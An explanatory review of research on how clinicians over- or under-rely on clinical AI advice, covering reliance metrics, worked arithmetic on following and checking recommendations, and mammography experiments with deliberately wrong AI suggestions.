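# Calibrated trust in clinical AI: over-trust, under-trust and how to train against each

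## What calibrated reliance on clinical AI means

Clinical AI is software that analyses patient data (a scan or a heart trace, for example) and gives a clinician a result to act on, such as a suspected diagnosis, a risk score or a mark on an image. The clinician usually makes the final decision and, because the software is sometimes wrong, has to judge how much to rely on it. Calibrated reliance means giving the software's output about as much weight as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Researchers in psychology, engineering and medicine study why clinicians rely on it too much or too little, and whether training or better design can help.

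A radiologist reading a screening mammogram sees nothing worrying, but the software marks a small cluster of white specks as suspicious. If the specks are an early cancer and she dismisses the mark, the patient goes home with an untreated tumour. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice that is right. Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, as she would if the specks were harmless and she deferred to the software. A healthy woman would then come back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

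Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma find three proposals in the academic debate for what a clinician should do when they disagree with an AI: defer to it, overrule it, or ask a second human. A clinician who always defers lets through every error the software makes. One who always overrules it loses the benefit every time the software catches something, and a second reader takes time that a screening service may not have. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal as following AI recommendations if and only if they are correct, and note that people often fail to do so. Deciding what counts as coming close to that ideal, and how to measure it, is harder than stating it.

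### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The vocabulary comes from research on automation in general. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and automation*, used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without regard to how rare the condition is. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the example of a breast-screening test that catches 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. A radiologist who dismisses such alarms will be right nine times in ten, so the habit is easy to acquire.

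In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argued that trust explains much of why people misuse automation or fail to use it. Their examples of misuse include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their examples of disuse include paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for a clinician means following the AI's advice, overriding it or checking it.

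Trust, in their words, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Workload, self-confidence and time also affect reliance, so an operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts her bank adviser but may still decide that following the advice is her best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

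Attitude and behaviour are only moderately related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, so differences in stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the system less.

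Even with a perfect correlation, a questionnaire could not show calibration. Calibration is a relation between a person's trust and the AI's reliability, and a score of 6 out of 7 reflects only the person's trust. Two radiologists can both circle 6 while one follows the software mostly when it is right and the other mostly when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adds that people can report high trust in a system because its answers match their own.

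Lee and See also divided the match between trust and capability into three parts. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is whether a person's level of trust matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds that capability, and distrust (or under-trust) falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Suppose the software is excellent at finding specks of calcium and mediocre at finding masses in dense tissue. A radiologist whose trust matches its average performance has the right level overall, but she trusts it too little on calcium and too much on masses. Calibrated trust in the full sense matches the AI's reliability on the case she is reading.

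### Four outcomes and two error rates

Schemmer and colleagues borrowed a procedure from research on human advice to observe reliance directly. The participant makes a decision, sees the advice, then decides again. When the diagnosis is a yes or no and the participant's first judgement differs from the AI's, exactly one of them is right. The participant can then switch or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives counts for a hypothetical radiologist who reads 100 scans this way and at first disagrees with the AI on 25.

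| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong refusal | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct refusal | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong switch | 2 |

Two error rates follow:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong switches ÷ (wrong switches + correct refusals)
- Under-reliance rate = wrong refusals ÷ (wrong refusals + correct switches)

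The over-reliance rate is calculated only over cases in which the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and the under-reliance rate only over cases in which she was initially wrong and the AI was right. Our radiologist over-relies in 2 of 10 cases (20%) and under-relies in 9 of 15 (60%). Many papers report the complements of these rates. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas for both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when switching would help, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their own answer when keeping it would help.

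Both rates leave out the other 75 scans, on which she and the software agreed from the start. If both call a scan clear and she signs it off as clear, her decision matches the advice, but she would have reached it anyway. Including these cases can reverse the conclusion. Suppose both were right on 70 of them and both wrong on 5, and she kept her answer every time. With these cases included, she "followed" right advice in 76 of 85 cases and wrong advice in 7 of 15, which makes her look gullible. But in 5 of those 7 cases the software only repeated a mistake she had already made, and her actual weakness is rejecting right advice.

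Agreeing with an AI can still do harm. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less once they agree with its conclusion, and a shared mistake hurts the patient as much as any other. But we can't tell from the final answer alone whether reliance on the AI caused the mistake.

Researchers need both rates because it is easy to improve one by worsening the other. A radiologist who never changes her mind has an over-reliance rate of zero and an under-reliance rate of 100%. One who flips a coin to decide whether to switch has a rate of 50% on each. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone whose switching is unrelated to whether the advice is right. A lower sum shows discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is different from trusting all advice more or less. The rates of the radiologist in our earlier example add up to 80%, so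 she has some ability to discriminate.

Nobody should expect both rates to reach zero. Suppose that advice of a certain kind is right 95 times in 100 and a radiologist has no practical way of telling which five are wrong. Following all 100 recommendations is well calibrated, but it still counts as over-reliance in any of those five cases that she had first read correctly, because the rates are calculated from outcomes that clinicians don't know when they decide.

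A good tool makes few errors, and only some of them fall on cases the clinician had right, so an experiment may offer very few chances to observe a wrong switch. Experimenters therefore often plant wrong recommendations to test whether users catch them.

### What lies behind the errors

Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, is one possible explanation for over-reliance. In experiments, wrong advice has made mammogram readers less likely to answer correctly. Lack of skill is another possible explanation. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, summarise earlier studies as showing that beginners tend to over-rely on AI because they are worse at spotting its mistakes, and that experts may tend to under-rely on it. If a trainee follows a wrong suggestion because she lacks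 the skill to read the scan, a warning about bias will not give her that skill.

Under-reliance also has at least two explanations. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, point instead to what they call self-anchoring bias, in which people stick to their first opinion and give too little weight to anyone else's. Studies of people taking advice from other people have found the same habit. If a doctor would also have ignored a colleague, her problem is not specific to algorithms, and reassuring her about the software would not address it.

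Over-reliance takes two forms. In a commission error, the clinician acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark. In an omission error, she misses a problem because the AI did not flag it. Omissions are harder to count because, if the marks are on the screen from the start, a radiologist may never look closely at an unmarked region, and then she forms no first judgement to compare with her last. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide before they saw the advice. This works well for measuring the four outcomes, but it removes the conditions in which this kind of omission would arise.

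### The Appropriate Reliance score and its rivals

Cabitza and colleagues tried to measure the quality of reliance with a single number. They pooled data from six simulated diagnostic settings with over 300 medical professionals, covering knee MRI, spinal X-rays, ECGs and three endoscopy tasks. Participants recorded a diagnosis and their confidence on a six-point scale, saw the AI's advice, then recorded both again. The Appropriate Reliance score is the share of all cases, including those where clinician and AI agreed, that count as successes. A case is a success if the clinician correctly switched to the AI's answer, correctly rejected it, or found the right answer after both had been wrong. If both were right, the case counts only if the clinician's confidence rose. If the AI's advice and both of the clinician's diagnoses were wrong, it counts only if confidence fell.

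The pooled score was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.33. Heart traces scored lowest (0.17) and spinal X-rays highest (0.39). On the scale Cabitza and colleagues propose, a score below 0.2 is "insufficient", 0.2 to 0.3 is "poor", and 0.6 or above is "excellent".

Much of this low score comes from the denominator, which includes every case, although the AI contradicted the clinician's first opinion in only 27% of them. Perfect handling of those disagreements would therefore have contributed about 0.27, and nearly everything above that would have had to come from shifts in confidence. Counting such shifts is defensible, since a second opinion that agrees ought to affect a doctor's confidence. But a doctor who is right and starts at 6 out of 6 cannot become more confident, and the formula lowers her score for it. With identical diagnoses, our invented radiologist would score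 0.14 if her confidence never moved and 0.89 if it moved the right way in every case of agreement. The formula does not support Bjelogrlic and colleagues' description of the result as "well below chance", because it has no fixed chance level.

In the same data, clinicians kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The paper's log-odds measures imply, by rough arithmetic, an under-reliance rate of around two thirds and an over-reliance rate below one fifth. (The paper prints two slightly different pooled values for each measure, and the estimate holds for both.) This supports the view that under-reliance was the larger problem in these simulations, though in the spinal X-ray study clinicians accepted right advice more often than they refused it. The two rates add up to roughly 80%, and a total below 100% means that clinicians accepted right advice more often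 than wrong advice, though the difference was modest. Average accuracy rose by 2 percentage points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the results section.

Raees and Papangelis found three competing schemes for classifying reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. The schemes differ, for example, on cases in which the clinician, the AI and the final answer are all wrong. The traditional scheme, used in ten studies, classes these cases as over-reliance. Schemmer's scheme, also used in ten, leaves them out. The third, used in two and based on how technology influences its users, classes them as "detrimental reliance". It also confusingly labels a correct switch to the AI's answer "beneficial over-reliance".

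Even studies that share a term may divide by different things. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as wrong switches divided by all initial disagreements, whoever was right. Here is what happens to the invented radiologist:

| Cases in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, split by who was right | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
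| All disagreements | 2 of 25 (8%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| All wrong advice; all right advice | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 of 85 (11%) |

Over-reliance figures of 8% and 47% can thus describe the same person on the same day. Agreement with the AI, another common measure, is no more reliable. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) used 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians to develop alternatives to measuring agreement, and report alignment of up to 81%. Such a figure could come from sound judgement, blind deference or clinicians and the AI simply reaching the same answer.

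Of the 22 studies in the review, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and how they rely on AI to judge hotel reviews or bird photographs may not tell us much about how radiologists rely on it to read mammograms.

### Why the pattern of the AI's errors matters

Whether people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice depends partly on how the AI fails. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If every error were random and undetectable, they argue, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the user on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. If some errors are systematic, a user who knows the pattern can do better by judging case by case, and may outperform both the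 AI alone and her own unaided judgment.

A failure mode is a recognisable kind of case or function in which the AI errs more often than usual. Aggregate accuracy training teaches users how often the AI is right overall. That can correct their general level of trust, but it gives a radiologist no reason to treat one mark differently from the next. Failure-specific training uses examples or practice to teach users where and how the AI fails, which they need to know to tell when to trust it and when not to. In theory, then, failure-specific training should work better. That prediction could be wrong if, for example, the patterns are too subtle to learn, or clinicians learn them and then distrust the tool everywhere.

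Schemmer's account also leaves out the evidence a clinician has besides the advice. An error with no pattern is undetectable only to someone who has nothing but the advice to go on. If the software reports a fracture, a radiologist can look at the bone in the image, and she may catch a mistake that no lesson on failure modes would have predicted. She is limited by the time and effort needed to find out whether the advice is right. Checking a marked spot on an X-ray may take a few seconds, but when the software predicts a risk of deterioration over the coming days, there may be nothing to look at yet.

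## The arithmetic of following, overriding and checking advice

How much a clinician loses by trusting an AI too much or too little depends on how often each of them is wrong, and on whether they go wrong on the same cases. Here is an invented example. A radiologist and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 scans, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 750 | 50 |
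| Radiologist wrong | 150 | 50 |

Alone, the radiologist is right on 800 scans and the AI on 900. They disagree on 200. Let h be the share of the 150 scans that only the AI gets right on which she follows it, and f the share of the 50 that only she gets right on which she follows it. (Her over-reliance rate, as defined earlier, is f, and her under-reliance rate is 1 − h.) Then:

Correct decisions = 750 + 150h + 50(1 − f)

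She makes 900 correct decisions if she always follows the AI and 800 if she never does. If she follows it in 20% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, she makes 820.

### Following more or less often

When she can't tell good advice from bad, h equals f, and every extra percentage point of following adds one correct decision, so her best policy is to follow every time. Following a 90% accurate tool only 90% of the time, as "calibrated trust" might seem to suggest, gives 890 correct decisions, ten fewer than always following.

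If a radiologist who has always followed the AI abandons it after one bad mistake, she drops from 900 correct readings in 1,000 to 800. The mistake may have been shocking, but it was one of the 100 already allowed for in the figure of 900. She loses less if she had been following the AI only some of the time.

If a tool is poor enough, rejecting its advice is the right policy. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that automation less than about 70–75% reliable can leave people doing worse than with none. That threshold is rough, and the more important fact in the example is that the AI is right in 150 of the disagreements and the radiologist in 50.

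She therefore has to know her own accuracy as well as the AI's. If she believes she is right 95% of the time, rejecting a 90% accurate tool looks sensible. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found this kind of overconfidence in an online experiment where people used an AI's probability estimates to help them judge whether statements were true. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better by copying it. They gave its estimates about the right weight but relied too much on their own judgement, so telling such people again how accurate the AI is would not address the problem.

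### Knowing which advice to follow

Discrimination is the gap between h and f. With perfect discrimination, the radiologist makes 950 correct decisions and gets the remaining 50 wrong because she and the AI give the same wrong answer. Modest discrimination isn't enough to beat following all the advice. If she accepts 70% of the advice that would help her and 10% of the advice that would hurt her, she makes 900 correct decisions, the same number as if she followed everything. At the rough rates implied by Cabitza and colleagues' simulations, accepting a third of the right advice and a fifth of the wrong, she would make 840.

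Now suppose 100 of the scans show dense tissue, which she can recognise at a glance, and the AI does badly on those scans.

| | Both right | Only AI right | Only radiologist right | Neither right | AI accuracy | Radiologist accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dense scans | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 90% |
| 900 other scans | 700 | 140 | 10 | 50 | 93% | 79% |

If she keeps her own judgement on the dense scans and follows the AI on the rest, she makes 90 + 840 = 930 correct decisions. She then follows the AI in 150 of the 200 disagreements, or 75%. A colleague who also follows it in 75% of disagreements, but picks them at random, makes 875 correct decisions. Their overall level of trust is the same, so her 55 extra correct decisions come from discrimination.

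Knowing the AI's overall accuracy cannot lead her to those 55 decisions, because the figure is the same for every scan. It can only persuade her to follow the AI instead of rejecting it, which brings her total to 900 at most. For someone who starts out rejecting everything, that is a gain of 100, and learning about the failure mode afterwards adds only 30 more. Failure-specific training can achieve a higher total in this example, but training on overall accuracy could still do more good in a department that ignores its software.

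A mathematical result points to the same limit. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules for combining probability estimates from several parties, such as a doctor and an AI, and calls a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate of them. It proves that "every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative", meaning that such a rule must, in essence, always defer to the same party. Combining judgements can still help when something more is known about the problem, such as a recognisable failure mode.

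In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability estimates. Before starting, they saw measures of the AI's performance and 50 example cases with its output. The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of them, so most would have done better by copying it. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The advice made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The experiment had no comparison group without the introductory material, so it can't show whether the material helped, but radiologists who had seen it were still not good at telling when to follow the AI.

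In the model that best fitted these data, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its estimates as independent of their own. In the invented example, if the errors were independent, the radiologist and the AI would both be wrong on 20 scans, which is less than 3% of the scans on which they agreed. They are actually both wrong on 50, about 6% of the scans on which they agree, so assuming independence would lead her to take the AI's agreement as stronger confirmation than it is.

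When a disease is rare, overall accuracy may not even show how much to trust a test. The breast-screening test that von Felten and colleagues describe is also right about 90% of the time. But among 1,000 women, 10 of them with cancer, 99 of its 107 alarms are false, while only 2 of the 893 women it clears have the disease. A radiologist should treat an alarm and an all-clear very differently, and the 90% figure doesn't show how reliable either one is. A test that cleared everyone would be 99% accurate but would miss all 10 cancers.

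### When a check is worth making

The radiologist can also check the advice, for instance by enlarging the marked area or pulling up last year's scan. For someone who would otherwise follow the AI, a check is worth making when:

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error when the advice is wrong, L is the loss she avoids by correcting it, and c is the time the check takes. L and c are both in minutes. Suppose she would give up an hour to prevent one wrong decision (L = 60) and a check reveals half of the errors (d = 0.5).

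| Scans | q | Value of a check | 5-minute check | 1-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.4 | 12 minutes | Worth it | Worth it |
| Others | 0.067 | 2 minutes | Not worth it | Worth it |
| All 1,000, on average | 0.1 | 3 minutes | Not worth it | Worth it |

The bottom row shows the calculation for someone who knows only the AI's overall accuracy. If a check takes five minutes, she will check nothing. If she also knows about the failure mode, she will spend 500 minutes checking the 100 dense scans and catch about 20 errors. But if a check takes one minute, she should check every scan whether or not she knows about the failure mode, so quick checks can partly replace that knowledge. With these numbers, the lesson on dense tissue helps her decide what to check only when a check takes between 2 and 12 minutes.

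The rule leaves several things out. If she has already read a dense scan herself, keeping her own answer takes no extra work and leaves 10 errors in 100, whereas following the AI unless a check exposes an error leaves 20. She should then override the AI without checking it. The rule also ignores the chance that a check misleads her into rejecting good advice.

The loss also varies from error to error. At L = 60, checking one of the screening test's all-clears is worth about four seconds, because so few are wrong. If the loss from a missed cancer is a hundred times as large, the same check is worth nearly seven minutes.

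### Over-reliance as a way to save effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people make roughly this calculation, though not necessarily consciously. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort. Solving the problem or checking the answer takes some, and people do it when they expect enough benefit. On this account, over-reliance is a choice that depends on effort and reward, and explanations reduce it only if they make checking much easier.

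They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. The researchers spread its errors across mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

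Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, where tracing a path unaided took the most work. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked less well than highlighting and no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the highlighted path turned blue where it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

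The difficulty results could also arise if people check just as often in hard mazes but miss the error more often. In the formula, d would fall while people's willingness to make the effort c stayed the same. The bonus experiment helps separate the two explanations because it changed the reward but not the mazes. Participants over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent, so effort explains at least part of their over-reliance.

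Whether the same holds for clinicians is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, worth more than 20% of the base payment, and found no significant effect. This may be because professionals already work about as carefully as they intend to. The maze explanations also made every wrong answer detectable, since the path shown visibly crossed a wall. A box on a mammogram shows where the software found something suspicious, but the radiologist still has to decide what it is.

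For verification to be worthwhile, the harm it is expected to prevent must outweigh the effort it takes. Bjelogrlic and colleagues, who apply the account to clinical AI, write that an explanation helps when it makes verification less burdensome than blind acceptance. Taken literally, this condition can't be met, because blind acceptance takes no effort at the moment of decision.

If people check advice only when they think it is worth the time, a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In the earlier example, the five-minute check is worthwhile only if more than one recommendation in six is wrong. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the radiologist checks everything and catches half the errors, so 10% of her decisions are wrong. When an upgrade cuts the AI's error rate to 12%, she stops checking, and 12% of her decisions are wrong. By her own valuation of an error, the five minutes she saves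 on each scan outweigh the extra wrong answers her patients get.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) proved a result of this kind and tested it on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs for a job that required mathematical skill. Dell'Acqua randomly varied the quality of the AI's recommendations and told the recruiters its quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI, and the effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

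In the newer fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but here the loss was too small to cancel the benefit of more precise information. Neither experiment involved clinicians. Together they suggest that people try less hard when the advice is good, and that the net effect depends on the task.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses a decision-maker who sees the AI's advice and then decides how much more information to gather. It proves that with only two possibilities, such as disease or no disease, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision, even if the person investigates less. This seems to contradict Dell'Acqua's theorem, which also concerns a two-way question, but the two models make different assumptions about the cost of a check.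 Dell'Acqua's model treats it as fixed, as does the checking rule above, while Chen and colleagues assume that resolving doubt costs less when less doubt remains. That may be true of looking harder at an image, but a biopsy costs the same however sure the doctor is.

Their guarantee fails when there are three possibilities. In their example, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. Without AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding. AI advice can make her sure enough to skip the tests, even though they would have improved her decisions on average.

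### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose the AI in the 1,000-scan example improves until it is right on 980. The AI and the radiologist are now both right on 790 scans, only the AI is right on 190, only the radiologist on 10, and neither on 10. Always rejecting the AI's advice would now give her 180 fewer correct decisions than always following it, compared with 100 before. Knowing exactly when to follow it would give her only 10 more than always following it, down from 50, and an average check is worth 0.6 minutes, down from 3. It makes sense for her to check less, so she will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

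People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they do look. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when one appeared in 10%, and 30% when one appeared in 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar gap among specialists. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the women had cancer, and missed 12% on average. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the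 clinic. False alarms were more common in the session, at 27% against 20%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew they were in a study when cancer was common but believed they were treating patients when it was rare. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would strengthen the case that rarity explains the result. They also note that caution about rare events is usually sensible. A radiologist who expects few cancers needs stronger evidence before she reports one, so she raises fewer false alarms but misses more disease.

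These studies concern rare targets in images. Applying their findings to rare AI errors is an inference, though research on automation supports it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people supervising automation detect more failures when it is less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the job by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that users are least likely to catch mistakes when a generally reliable system fails while they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

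A second reader may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of positive cases tend to miss the same cases, so combining their answers does not average out their errors.

Seeing an AI fail may make people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a non-clinical study of people overseeing AI agents, participants who had just seen an obvious failure resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When the AI completed one task correctly in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These samples are too small to show how fast vigilance fades.

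### Assumptions that can fail

The gain from 900 to 930 in the original example requires the radiologist to recognise all the dense scans and no others. If she recognises only half of them, she gains 15. If she also starts to distrust the AI on ordinary scans, she loses about 14 correct decisions for every 100 on which she overrides it with her own reading. Doing this on about 210 of the 900 ordinary scans would cancel the full gain of 30.

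Users may not exploit a pattern in a model's errors even when one exists. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 laypeople to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with advice from two models. They had trained one on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases, which pushes a model towards diagnosing dengue. The imbalance disrupted participants' ability to rely on the AI appropriately, although a user could in principle learn to discount the skewed advice. Doctors who knew about the fault in advance might do better.

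Learning when to override the AI also helps only while the AI keeps failing on the same kinds of cases. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy on dense scans from 60% to 95%. A radiologist who is 90% accurate on those scans and still overrides the AI, as she was taught, now makes 5 fewer correct decisions in every 100. A new scanner or a different group of patients can also create failures that nobody has taught her to expect. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may keep making confident predictions on cases unlike those it learned from, so its stated confidence may not alert her.

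Finally, overriding helps only if the clinician is more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI tends to fail, and those cases are often hard for people too. Overriding the AI on the dense scans helped only because the clinician was right on 90 of them. A trainee who is right on 55 would do better to follow an AI that is right on 60.

Progress in AI can remove the advantage of combining it with people. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement for fact-checking with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the uncertain cases to people. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, people would still handle a substantial though much smaller share of cases, but the combined accuracy would be only negligibly better than the AI's alone. They based that estimate on the earlier participants' behaviour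 rather than a new experiment, and it covers only fact-checking. Radiologists, by contrast, often have a patient's history that the software lacks, and in the 2023 chest X-ray experiment having that history made their assessments more accurate.

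## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong advice

A good tool makes few errors, so researchers studying how clinicians handle wrong advice have to make the errors common. In the planted-error design, they collect cases whose true answer they know, for example from a biopsy or years of follow-up. They attach a recommendation to each case and make some of them wrong on purpose, and the clinicians don't know which ones. A similar design uses a real tool and fills the test set with cases that the tool got wrong.

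The measured effect of wrong advice depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. Suppose a radiologist is right on 70% of cases when she works alone, 85% when she gets right advice and 45% when she gets wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 40 points, but only 25 of those are harm from wrong advice, and the other 15 are the benefit of right advice. To separate the two, researchers need to test her without advice. To find out whether it matters that the advice came from a machine, they also need to give her the same wrong advice from a person. Few experiments include all of these comparisons, and most disputes over the results arise from a missing comparison.

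### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) takes the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Broadly, a higher category means a more suspicious finding, and the category helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a newly developed AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

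| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist thus got two or three of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms right, and a very experienced one got five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America. Dratsch told the society that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence radiologists, especially the less experienced, but the effect on the most experienced surprised him.

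These very large differences do not measure the harm from wrong advice. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. The right and wrong suggestions also belonged to different mammograms, so some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty.

A score of 19.8% also doesn't mean that the radiologists copied the AI the other 80% of the time, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader torn between her own view and the suggestion can settle on a third answer that is also wrong. Confusing categories 1 and 2 would hardly matter to a patient, since both mean that she returns to routine screening, but putting a benign finding in category 4 usually leads to a biopsy. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the other two groups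 to follow a suggestion that was too high, the kind of mistake that sends healthy women for more tests.

The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system more than its accuracy justified. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, the chance of another success after ten in ten trials is about 92%, but the suggestions that followed were right 70% of the time. The opening cases were in effect aggregate accuracy training with a false figure. Radiologists could correct that impression only by recognising the system's errors, which requires being able to read the mammogram without help. This may have widened the gap between the experience groups.

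### Missed cancers and false alarms

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real errors made by a commercial tool from the company Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with the tool, which marked every region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 mammograms from women without cancer.

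The first round gave the researchers an independent judgement from each reader on every image, which they needed to measure omission errors.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers detected) to 39% with it (about five or six). On the 14 false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI (about three healthy women cleared) to 39% with it (about five or six).

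Automation bias would explain why readers did worse on cancers that the software missed. But it also seems to predict that readers will recall more healthy women when the software gives false alarms, and the readers recalled fewer.

Part of the explanation is that false alarms are easier to check than missed cancers. A false alarm marks a spot, so the reader can look at it and dismiss it in a few seconds if it seems harmless. When the AI misses a cancer, it marks nothing, so she has to search the whole image as carefully as she would without the AI, which is the work it seems to save her.

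The ease of checking explains why readers resisted the false alarms, but not why they did better than they had with no alarms. Both changes could instead come from one habit of treating anything the AI does not rate as very suspicious as clear. Without AI, the readers recalled about four in five of these healthy women, so the images must have looked worrying to people too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these images, a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, and only two did with it.

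The study counts a score of 35 out of 100 as a false positive because it is above 10, but a reader who was already worried about that part of the breast might find such a low score reassuring. If that happened often, the readers were deferring to the AI on both sets of cases, and deferring improved their results on one set. The higher specificity would then be poor evidence that they can tell right marks from wrong ones.

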